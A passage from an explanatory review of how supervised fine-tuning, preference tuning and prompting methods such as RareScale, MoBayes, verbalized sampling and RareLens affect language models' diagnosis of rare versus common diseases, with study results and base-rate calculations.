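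These effects are probably larger than those of a model's typical suggestion. A screening result goes from a laboratory to the parents, while a doctor who sees a rare disease eighth on a model's list can dismiss it without worrying anyone. A patient who consults a chatbot directly sees the suggestion without a doctor reviewing it first.

### When a lower probability changes what a doctor does

Whether a false alarm is worth risking depends on how bad it is compared with a missed diagnosis. If p is the probability of R, following up makes sense when

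$$\frac{\text{harm of a missed diagnosis}}{\text{harm of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where the harm of a missed diagnosis means the harm that following up would have prevented.

If a patient's findings warrant a 33% probability of R, following up is worthwhile when a missed diagnosis is at least twice as harmful as a false alarm. If preference tuning reduced that probability to 0.9%, as in the earlier calculation with 60% of raters preferring the common disease, following up would seem worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 115 times as harmful as a false alarm. If tuning instead raised the probability to 97%, following up would seem worthwhile even if a false alarm were almost 29 times as harmful as a miss.

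Some decisions would be the same at 0.9% as at 33%. If R is fatal without treatment and a cheap blood test can detect it, a doctor should order the test at either probability. But suppose confirming R requires a biopsy, and missing it is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The patient should then have the biopsy at 33%, but a doctor who trusted the model's figure of 0.9% would not order it.

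## Training on rare-disease cases: DermCase, MINT and RareSeek-R1

Several teams have tuned models on data chosen to improve rare-disease diagnosis. Their models became much better at naming the diseases they trained on, mostly because of SFT. DPO usually added little after SFT, although another preference method did much better than SFT alone. None of the teams reported whether their models also began to suggest rare diseases for patients with common ones.

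### How the teams built their training data

*Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes DermCase, a set of 6,354 skin cases from published case reports. The cases cover 2,101 conditions, of which 1,277 appear only once. But the most frequent diagnoses are common diseases: basal cell carcinoma (86 cases), squamous cell carcinoma (83) and psoriasis (78). Many of the cases of common diseases are probably atypical, as with Eurorad's teaching cases. Each question gives the patient's history and test results but does not describe the skin, which the model has to examine in photographs.

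The team used 5,583 cases for training and kept 771 for testing. For SFT, a language model turned each report into a worked answer with five steps of reasoning. For DPO, the worked answer was the preferred one, and a language model wrote rejected answers with deliberate mistakes:

- Some rejected answers reach a plausible but wrong diagnosis through three or four errors, such as anchoring, premature closure or neglect of base rates.
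- Others reach the right diagnosis through faulty logic, such as misusing prevalence figures or relying too much on the classic presentation.

Both kinds of rejected answer match the preferred answer in format and approximate length, so the model can't learn to prefer an answer for its style. In one example, a biopsy has confirmed basal cell carcinoma, but the rejected answer reinterprets the biopsy, plays down the lesion's typical rolled border and ends with a diagnosis of actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun-damaged skin.

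These pairs do not consistently favour rare diseases. The instructions for writing wrong answers define neglect of base rates as overestimating rare conditions and underestimating common ones, so a pair built on this error trains the model to give a rare disease less weight. The number of pairs, 10,308, is also exactly twice 5,154, a figure Liu and colleagues give for their training cases. Each case therefore probably supplied one rejected answer of each kind. If so, half the pairs have the same diagnosis in the preferred and rejected answers.

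Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, let another model supply the preferences. Their method, MINT, works as follows:

1. GestaltMML, a model trained on facial photographs, clinical findings and demographic details, ranks 528 diseases for each of 6,522 patients with genetic disorders.
2. The ten diseases it ranks highest become the preferred answer. If the first one is wrong, the team replaces it with the confirmed diagnosis.
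3. The ten diseases it ranks lowest become the rejected answer.
4. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small language model, trains on these pairs. It receives only a text description of each patient.

The text model can therefore learn from the photographs without seeing them. By default, MINT uses odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT and preference tuning in a single stage. It minimises

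$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and σ is the logistic function. The first term is the usual SFT loss on the preferred answer. The second gets smaller as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. ORPO has no reference model and no KL penalty, and β is simply the weight of the preference term.

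*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 tuned in two supervised stages, without preference data. The first used 149,341 texts about rare diseases, including 48,852 patient records, 30,101 case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. The second used 17,477 examples of step-by-step diagnostic reasoning. Clinicians wrote 500 of these, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the rest.

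### Gains from supervised fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues report that SFT raised accuracy on the DermCase test by 95.61%, 151.55% and 52.82% in three models that read both images and text. They put the further gain from DPO at under 0.6%, which is at most four more correct answers if it means percentage points. A back-calculation from the SFT gains gives these numbers of correct answers out of 771:

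| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 114 (14.8%) | 223 (28.9%) | at most 227 (29.4%) |
| MedGemma-4B | 97 (12.6%) | 244 (31.6%) | at most 248 (32.2%) |
| MedGemma-27B | 195 (25.3%) | 298 (38.7%) | at most 302 (39.2%) |

The published accuracies before tuning are slightly higher, at 15.3%, 13.0% and 26.1%, probably because they cover a different selection of cases.

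SFT also made the two MedGemma models' differential diagnoses more precise, but the lists included fewer of the alternatives in the reference answers. As with Olmo 3, SFT narrowed the models' output before preference tuning began, although here it also made them much more accurate.

RareSeek-R1 improved considerably with SFT alone. To measure the effect of each stage, Yang and colleagues put several general and medical models through the same training. These are the top-1 results, with the average gains across those models in percentage points:

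| Test set | Cases | RareSeek-R1 | Comparison model | Gain from first stage | Gain from second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the training hospitals | 4,306 | 68.4% | o1, 48.7% | 11.8 | 9.5 |
| Records from other hospitals | 283 | 71.9% | GPT-5, 57.8% | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| RareBench | 1,197 | 39.2% | GPT-5, 35.3% | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The gains were smallest on RareBench, which provides lists of findings instead of full records. Some of the improvement on hospital records may therefore come from learning how Chinese hospitals write them. Even the 283 records from other hospitals came from the same regional data platform as some of the training records.

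The quality of the worked answers also matters. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter "teacher" model 18,388 published cases with their correct diagnoses and had it write reasoning that led to each diagnosis. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter "student" model on this reasoning to diagnose new cases without being given the answer.

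The teacher often wrote phrases such as "the ground truth is nemaline myopathy", and the student learned to write them too. They appeared in 33.9% of its test answers, and the disease named in the phrase was wrong 89.1% of the time. When the team deleted these phrases from the training data, the student's accuracy rose from 17.2% to 19.6%. Before training, the student scored 6.9%. The teacher scored 15.5% when it diagnosed the cases without being given the answer.

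Even the best of these scores is low. A simple search that copied the diagnosis from the training case with the most similar wording was right 39.4% of the time. Reports of the same rare disease often share unusual terms, so a model could score higher on this test by learning those terms without getting better at weighing evidence.

### What preference tuning added

In DermCase, DPO improved results by at most four answers out of 771, which could easily be chance. DPO added little new information, because its preferred answers were the same worked answers the models had already trained on in SFT. The learning rate was also 40 times lower than in SFT, so the models may have changed very little. Savage and colleagues had found a clear gain from DPO, using wrong exam options as the rejected answers.

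MINT gives a more mixed picture. Wang and colleagues tested the text model on 386 patients from the same database as the training patients. They also used 5,980 synthetic clinical notes based on records from the Phenopacket Store, and separated the diseases in the training data from those outside it. The table gives top-10 accuracy:

| Method | 386 patients | Notes, diseases in training | Notes, other diseases |
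|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 5.19% | 5.13% | 20.00% |
| With retrieval | 6.52% | 30.11% | 24.17% |
| SFT | 37.53% | 46.40% | 9.16% |
| SFT, then DPO | 38.49% | 60.99% | 9.48% |
| MINT with ORPO | 52.99% | 66.91% | 10.48% |

On the 386 patients, DPO improved on SFT by about one percentage point, or roughly four patients. In four other small models, the effect of DPO ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.2. On the notes about diseases in the training data, however, DPO added almost 15 points. ORPO beat SFT in all five models, by 9 to 26 points.

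So preference tuning can add a good deal beyond SFT, but it is less clear that the preferences themselves caused ORPO's advantage, because the team did not run ORPO with the same settings and the preference term switched off. The settings seem to matter a lot. Llama 3.1 8B was slightly better than the 3B model before tuning, but after ORPO it reached only 25.9%, while the 3B model reached 53.0%.

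An experiment that varied the number of rejected diseases provides more direct evidence that preference data matter. With ten preferred and ten rejected diseases per patient, top-10 accuracy was 53.9%. It fell to 38.1% with 15 rejected diseases, 26.1% with 20 and 20.2% with 30. The preferred lists did not change, so the longer rejected lists caused the drop. With 20 or more rejected diseases, the model did worse than after SFT alone.

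Wang and colleagues suggest that too many rejected diseases dilute the training signal. Another possible reason is that every rejected disease is the correct diagnosis for some other patient. With 528 diseases and 6,522 patients, the average disease is the correct diagnosis about 12 times. It appears on about 124 preferred lists and, with 30 rejected diseases per patient, about 371 rejected lists. Training could then make a disease less probable in general, even for the patients who have it.

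In one example, the model after SFT ranked hypertrichosis (excessive hair growth) above Cornelia de Lange syndrome for a patient who had the syndrome. MINT reversed the order. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which hypertrichosis was rejected for patients with the syndrome's facial features. But the rejected lists contain the ten least probable diseases out of 528, which would seldom include a disease that resembles the right one. The model more likely learned the distinction from the preferred lists.

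### Rare diseases missing from the training data

On the notes about other diseases, SFT cut top-10 accuracy from 20.00% to 9.16%, and preference tuning barely changed that. Of the 396 diseases in these notes, 377 never appeared on a preferred or rejected list. The model had evidently learned to choose from the diseases in its training data, and so missed more of the rare diseases outside it.

Here, tuning lowered accuracy on rare diseases, but SFT caused nearly all of the loss, and the training data favoured other rare diseases instead of common ones. A similar loss in a general chat model could therefore come from gaps in its SFT examples.

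Diseases with only a few training cases also benefit less. Singh and colleagues divided their 250 test diseases into four groups by the number of training cases:

| Median number of training cases | Student (phrases deleted) | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13.3% | 14.8% |
| 13 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| 25 | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| 59 | 29.8% | 17.7% |

The student outperformed the teacher only on diseases with more training cases. All of these diseases are rare, so the pattern reflects how often each appeared in the training data. Training on published cases could therefore favour the rare diseases that doctors write about most.

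Developers can try to correct such imbalances by giving less frequent material more weight. *QoQ-Med* (2025) does this with a reinforcement learning method, Domain-aware Relative Policy Optimization (DRPO). DRPO builds on GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that score above the average for that question. If most questions come from a few medical domains, those domains dominate the training.

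DRPO divides each domain's training signal by the model's average score on that domain's questions multiplied by the square root of the number of questions. For a domain with 10,000 questions and an average score of 0.8, the divisor is 80. For a domain with 100 questions and an average score of 0.2, the divisor is 2, so each question in the smaller domain counts 40 times as much. A second adjustment gives more weight to small or difficult groups of questions within a domain.

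This should help with neglected types of medical data, such as a less common kind of scan. But a rare disease can also occur in a large domain such as chest X-rays, where the adjustment for difficulty might help if the model sometimes gets the question right. If all its answers are wrong and score zero, none is above average, so the adjustment has no training signal to increase.

Retrieval, which lets a model look up disease descriptions when it answers, may be a better remedy for diseases the model has learned little about. It was the only method in the MINT study that improved accuracy on diseases outside the training data. Using only the patients' findings, RareSeek-R1 had a top-1 accuracy of 21.0% on 5,213 records from the Phenopacket Store, below Exomiser's 27.0%. Retrieval from a database that links diseases, genes and findings raised RareSeek-R1's accuracy to 41.4%. Some of that gain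 may reflect the overlap described earlier, in which disease descriptions draw on the same papers as the test cases.

### The risk of overcalling rare diseases

A training set of mostly rare diseases gives a model the wrong base rates for an ordinary clinic. Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of patients with the common disease C and the rare disease R from the running example, and learns the data perfectly. If a patient's findings are 50 times more probable under R, the model will give R a probability of 98% (odds of 50 to 1), when the correct figure is 33%. It will also give R a probability of about 34% in patients without those findings, although only 0.5% of them have it.

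The studies are closer to a more extreme case in which C is missing from the training data. In MINT, every list contains only genetic disorders, and the model is prompted for exactly ten "potential rare diseases", so it never has to choose between a rare disease and a common one. Wang and colleagues checked that its scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning held up, but those tests don't measure overcalling in diagnosis.

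All the patient records used to train and test RareSeek-R1 also come from people with rare diseases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no explicit way to exclude common diseases, and they expect this to cause missed rare diagnoses. Given its training, the model seems at least as likely to make the opposite error and diagnose a rare disease in someone who has a common one.

One result suggests that RareSeek-R1 relies heavily on prior estimates of how likely each disease is. Given only the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for the visit), it ranked the right disease first in 47.5% of the records from the training hospitals. A brief complaint would rarely identify a rare disease in an ordinary clinic, but this test covers only 75 diseases, and the model may have learned which of them these hospitals see most often. Some complaints may also have mentioned an earlier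 diagnosis.

A model like this could still be useful in a specialist clinic, where most patients have rare diseases. Nine physicians made diagnoses from 110 records of patients with rare neurological and metabolic disorders, then did so again two weeks later with RareSeek-R1's suggestions. Junior physicians' average accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.5%, and senior physicians' from 57.6% to 67.0%. Like the orthopaedic study, this one had no control group, and it could not detect overcalling because every patient had a rare disease.

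DermCase is the most promising place to look for overcalling because it includes some common diseases. Its three most frequent diagnoses should account for about 30 of the 771 test cases. Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy by disease, and even if they did, 30 cases would be enough to detect only a large effect.

### Preference tuning with general data

MINT is good evidence against the claim that preference tuning inherently suppresses rare diagnoses. DPO raised accuracy on rare diseases in the training data from 46% to 61%. This fits the earlier theoretical result that whether tuning suppresses or favors rare diagnoses depends on the preference data. But the preference pairs in MINT compared rare diseases with one another, so the result is only weak evidence about what happens when raters compare a common diagnosis with a rare one.

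Liu and colleagues also tested existing models that had gone through preference tuning for general reasoning. The developers of InternVL2.5 released versions with and without a stage called Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which combines DPO with a method that labels each answer as simply good or bad. These are the results on DermCase before any training on skin cases:

| InternVL2.5 size | Accuracy: without MPO, with MPO | Share of reference alternatives listed: without MPO, with MPO |
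|---|---|---|
| 2B | 6.2%, 4.3% | 27.3%, 29.0% |
| 4B | 15.3%, 10.2% | 35.3%, 36.0% |
| 8B | 12.2%, 11.8% | 39.7%, 41.3% |

All three models became less accurate in their final diagnosis, but their differentials included slightly more of the reference alternatives. If the same pattern held for rare diseases, general preference tuning would make a model less likely to rank a rare disease first but no less likely to mention it.

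Part of the fall in accuracy may not be real. A language model judged whether each diagnosis was correct, and the 4B model's score on a simpler measure, which compares the wording of its diagnoses with the reference, fell only from 0.110 to 0.107. The published tables also appear to contain at least one error, since they list a different model, LLaVA-1.6, with an accuracy of 20.6% in one table and 3.5% in another.

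Even if the fall is real, it could be a general loss of accuracy across common and rare diseases. A researcher could test this by labelling the DermCase diagnoses by prevalence and comparing the two versions of each model on common and rare diseases separately.

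## Prompts, candidate lists and separate probability calculations

Developers and users can also try to improve a model's diagnoses without retraining it, by rewording the prompt, giving the model a list of rare diseases to consider, or calculating the probabilities with a separate program. The largest gains so far came from systems that added medical information from outside the model, and most of the tests used simulated patients. There is less evidence that rewording the prompt is enough. None of the diagnostic tests compares models before and after preference tuning, so a remedy that works could be correcting an effect of that tuning or some other weakness.

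### RareScale's list of rare candidates

In RareScale, a small model proposes up to five rare diseases and a large model decides whether to use them. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. An older kind of diagnostic program, whose rules come from medical experts, generates simulated patients with 575 rare diseases. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns each patient's symptoms into a conversation with a doctor.
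2. A small Llama 3.1 model trains on these conversations and learns to list rare diseases that could explain the symptoms.
3. A large model, such as GPT-4o, reads a new conversation and writes five diagnoses of its own. It then considers the small model's candidates and picks the best five from both lists, discarding any that don't fit.

These are the results for GPT-4o, since superseded, on 3,403 test conversations:

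| Source of the rare candidates | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No candidates | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o itself | 26.0% | 52.7% |
| The small model | 33.1% | 74.4% |

The small model's list raised top-5 accuracy by almost 18 percentage points but top-1 accuracy by only about 4. Schumacher and colleagues think this is probably how the system should behave, because a common disease should often come first. When GPT-4o wrote the list of rare candidates itself, its accuracy fell slightly, so the gain came from the small model's extra knowledge rather than from a reminder to consider rare diseases.

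The small model's list included the right disease in 88.8% of these cases, so GPT-4o must have dropped the right disease in at least 14% of them. That looks like underweighting, but Schumacher and colleagues warn that the small model alone would probably suggest rare diagnoses too often. It trained only on patients with rare diseases, and the expert program behind its training data has no entry for conditions like the common cold. With ordinary patients, GPT-4o would have to reject most of the small model's suggestions. The team did not test whether GPT-4o does this, because every test patient had a rare disease.

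The gain would probably be smaller with real patients. The same expert program generated both the training and the test patients, and the team kept only those for whom the program ranked the intended disease first. Medical students agreed that the intended disease was possible in about 90% of the cases they checked, but they were told to assume that the patient had a rare disease and that doctors had ruled out more common conditions.

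Part of the gain may also come from wording, since the candidates may in some cases have supplied the name that the scoring expected. Under a more detailed scoring scheme, the share of GPT-4o's lists with an exact match rose from 22.8% to 55.8%, while the share with only a very close match fell from 19.9% to 8.8%.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues designed a prompting method called verbalized sampling to counter the effects of typicality bias. Their prompt tells the model to give five possible responses, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it also works with closed models.

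In theory, a tuned model tends to give the most typical response to a prompt. When asked for a joke about coffee, it tends to give a very familiar one, but when asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, with probabilities that resemble what the model learned in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked for US states in this way, the average probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

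In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy, and larger models benefited more.

Later results are less favourable. In *Creative Priming* (2026), verbalized sampling produced more varied answers than the paper's own technique on all four models tested, but it scored lower on quality than direct prompting on two of them, including GPT-5.4 (85.2 compared with 89.7). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did no better overall than simply asking for all the possible answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

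None of these experiments involved diagnosis, and no published trial seems to have tested verbalized sampling on it. The benefit might be small, because doctors usually ask for a list of diagnoses anyway. The method could also introduce a new error if a model's probabilities for diseases matched how often text mentions them, as they did for US states. The model would then favour the diseases that doctors write about most.

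Even so, there is some reason to ask for probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A all 200 times. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right percentages, although it probably only had to repeat them from the prompt.

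Their test on 100 opinion survey questions was harder. When GPT-4o estimated how the public would answer, it put an average of 22% of the probability on the wrong options. When it answered as 100 different people and the researchers counted the answers, the error was 46%.

Jang and colleagues also gave five simple sampling tasks, such as tossing a fair coin, to versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, from successive stages of its training. The average share of misplaced probability rose from 24% in the base model to 32% after SFT, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning, so DPO increased it about as much as SFT did.

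If the same happens with diagnoses, a tuned model might seldom name the rare disease R when it gives a single answer, yet still give R a reasonable probability when asked to estimate it. But the probabilities of a patient's possible diagnoses are much harder to work out than those of a coin toss, and the percentages that models stated in Gao and colleagues' hospital test were little better than guesses.

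### One step of MoBayes's calculation

*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to phrase questions and turn a patient's replies into structured findings, and leaves all probability calculations to a conventional program. The program stores the base rate of each disease and how often each finding occurs in people with that disease. After each reply, it updates the probability of every disease and chooses the question that should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis most. It gives a diagnosis once one disease's probability passes a set threshold, and gives none if it runs out of questions first.

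For a reply that confirms a finding, the update is

$$P_{\text{new}}(d) \propto P_{\text{old}}(d) \times \big[c \, P(\text{finding} \mid d) + (1 - c)\big]$$

where d is a disease and c is the system's confidence in the reply. A clear "yes" has a c of 1, which gives the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. "I think so" has a c of 0.5.

In the running example, the rare disease R starts at about 1% and the common disease C at 99%. Suppose the program checks for a finding present in 50% of people with R and 1% of people with C. If the answer is a clear "yes", the program multiplies R's 1% by 0.5 and C's 99% by 0.01, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. This gives R the same 33% as before.

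The result changes drastically if the patient hedges:

| Confidence in the reply (c) | Effective likelihood ratio for R | New probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5% |

Setting c to 0.5 amounts to assuming that people without the finding would say "I think so" half as often as people with it. If they would say it much less often, the program underweights R. A Bayesian program can therefore make the same error as a language model, but its assumptions are visible, and a developer can correct them.

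### Common and rare diseases in the MoBayes tests

Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on 50 simulated patients from the DDXPlus dataset. The program took its base rates and likelihoods from about a million other patients in the same dataset. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, handled the language. For comparison, the much larger GPT-5.4 questioned and diagnosed the patients alone:

| Disease frequency | Patients | GPT-5.4 alone: top-1, top-3 | MoBayes: top-1, top-3 |
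|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 55%, 85% | 90%, 100% |
| Medium | 17 | 71%, 88% | 71%, 88% |
| Rare | 13 | 54%, 77% | 69%, 77% |

"Rare" here means the least frequent third of the diseases in DDXPlus, whether or not they meet a legal definition.

Kesmen and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's results to a bias toward diseases that appear often in medical text. GPT-5.4's top-1 accuracy does not support this, because it was almost the same on common and rare diseases and highest on those in between. The gap between common and rare diseases was much larger for MoBayes, at 21 percentage points. Among the 13 patients with rare diseases, MoBayes ranked the right disease first for two more than GPT-5.4 did, and each system had it in the top three for ten.

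The argument for a bias relies on another score, which combines a system's accuracy among the patients it diagnosed with the share of patients it diagnosed. GPT-5.4 scored 67 on common diseases and 61 on rare ones, but MoBayes had a larger drop, from 95 to 83.

Chance could explain much of this. In another run with what appears to be the same setup, MoBayes was right about 14 of the 20 patients with common diseases, instead of 18. The team then repeated that run with equal base rates for all diseases. The number of correct diagnoses rose from 8 to 10 for rare diseases, fell from 13 to 11 for those of medium frequency and stayed the same for common ones. Bayes' rule predicts some shift toward rare diseases, but a difference of two patients is weak evidence of how large that shift is.

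A further experiment gives better support for a bias. Kesmen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 estimate how often various findings occur in 18 diseases, then used its estimates to simulate patients and to run MoBayes. On the combined score, GPT-5.4 alone got 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones, while MoBayes got 83 and 84. They conclude that GPT-5.4 had the necessary knowledge but could not apply it consistently. However, they drew the patients from a pool with equal numbers for each disease, and a doctor who correctly relied on real base rates would also do worse on the rare diseases in such a sample.

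In this experiment, GPT-5.4 alone had a top-1 accuracy of 72% and MoBayes had 70%, so much of MoBayes's lead on DDXPlus may come from the million patient records. MoBayes still helped the small model, since GPT-5.4-nano alone scored 52%.

The stored probabilities also have to match the patients being diagnosed. When the team tested the program on patients simulated from another model's estimates, its accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, partly because it recognised only 43% of the patients' findings. The program cannot diagnose any disease that is missing from its database, and no one has reliable likelihoods for most rare diseases.

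### Reasoning prompts and closed lists

Kesmen and colleagues also tested whether a better prompt could replace the separate program. GPT-5.4-nano questioned 100 simulated patients from DDXPlus and 100 based on US medical licensing exam questions. This is its top-1 accuracy with four prompts, and the accuracy of MoBayes using the same model:

| Method | DDXPlus | Exam cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 52% | 71% |
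| Build and refine a differential diagnosis at each turn | 42% | 40% |
| State probabilities and update them with likelihood ratios | 60% | 63% |
| Choose from a closed list of the possible diseases | 40% | 40% |
| MoBayes | 82% | 70% |

None of the four prompts was reliably the best. The Bayesian prompt, an instruction to update probabilities, did best on DDXPlus, but its lead over step-by-step reasoning could be chance, and it did worse on the exam cases. With a different patient simulator on DDXPlus, those two prompts tied at 41%, and the closed list scored slightly higher, at 45%.

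MoBayes kept a large lead with both DDXPlus simulators, so running the calculation on suitable data evidently works better than telling a language model to apply Bayes' rule. On the exam cases, where GPT-5.4-nano had to supply the likelihoods, MoBayes did no better than step-by-step reasoning.

The comparison has no result for GPT-5.4-nano with an ordinary prompt on the same patients, so it can't show whether any of the four prompts is an improvement. It also doesn't separate common diseases from rare ones.

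### Combining the lists of eleven models

*RareLens* describes a system that combines several unmodified language models. At the first visit, eleven models each list five possible diseases with confidence scores. A separate program, trained on cases with known diagnoses, then ranks all the candidates. The system's top-1 accuracy was about eight percentage points higher than that of GPT-5, the best single model.

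The models' lists had little in common and together contained an average of 26.7 different diseases per case. The ranking program still put the right disease first in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten models got wrong. But it learned only from patients with rare diseases, so these results don't show how it would rank diseases for a patient with a common one.

Another part of the system, a screening model, does cover common diseases. The developers fine-tuned it to estimate from the first visit whether a patient has any rare disease, so here they did change a model's weights. It detected 77.8% of the patients with rare diseases and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others. In the test set, 27% of patients had a rare disease, and about 82% of the flags were correct.

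The developers estimate that 3.5% to 5.9% of the general population has a rare disease. At that prevalence, the same error rates would make only 30% to 43% of the flags correct, or 1.3 to 2.3 false alarms for each correct flag. The true share could be lower, because many of the rare cases came from published reports and many of the others from hospital records, so the model may have learned to recognise differences in how the cases were written.

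The developers also had 23 physicians assess 1,287 cases, 371 of them rare. Without help, they suspected a rare disease in 36.9% of the rare cases. After seeing the system's output, they suspected one in 56.9%, while wrongly suspecting one in other patients about as often as before. This is encouraging evidence that suggestions can make doctors consider rare diseases without causing many more false alarms. But the physicians saw the output only after giving their own answer, so reconsidering the case may explain part of the improvement.

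### What a user can do now

A doctor or patient can try several of these ideas with an ordinary chat model. A reasonable prompt asks for about five diagnoses, common or rare, with a probability for each and the test that would best distinguish them. R can then appear on the list even when C belongs at the top. It also makes sense to mention the type of clinic, because base rates in a genetics clinic are very different from those in a family practice.

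The stated probabilities will be rough. One way to check them is to ask again in a new conversation, describing the same findings in different words. If R's probability jumps from 1% to 30%, neither number is a good basis for a decision. A doctor who can find base rates and likelihood ratios in the medical literature can instead do MoBayes's calculation by hand for the leading candidates.

Simply telling a model to look for rare diseases is riskier. In Nadkarni and Omar's experiment, telling three leading models not to miss rare or serious diseases made them follow misleading cues more often. In the RareScale tests, GPT-4o's own list of rare candidates did not help it.

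Schumacher and colleagues suggest that family doctors consider the rare candidates only after ruling out common diseases or after treatment for them has failed. This would limit false alarms, but waiting is not always safe. Their example, pulmonary legionellosis, resembles flu or ordinary pneumonia and can be fatal without the right antibiotics.

Each remedy could also produce more false alarms:

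| Remedy | How it could raise false alarms |
|---|---|
| RareScale | The small model may propose rare diseases for patients with common ones, and the large model may accept too many of them. |
| Verbalized sampling | One version of the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below 10%. For the patient in the running example, that would exclude both C and R and fill the list with less probable diseases. |
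| Bayesian prompt | The model may overestimate how strongly a finding points to a rare disease. |
| MoBayes | Equal base rates would make the program overestimate rare diseases. The language model may also record findings that the patient doesn't have. |
| RareLens | More models propose more diseases, and the ranking program has learned only from patients with rare ones. |

Across six language models, MoBayes made 83 wrong diagnoses on DDXPlus. In 41 of them, it had recorded at least three findings that the patient did not have.

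MoBayes users can limit false alarms directly by raising the minimum probability it requires before it gives a diagnosis. With no minimum, it diagnosed all 50 patients and was correct for 78% of them. With a minimum of 95%, it was correct for 88% of the patients it diagnosed, but it left 36% of patients without a diagnosis.
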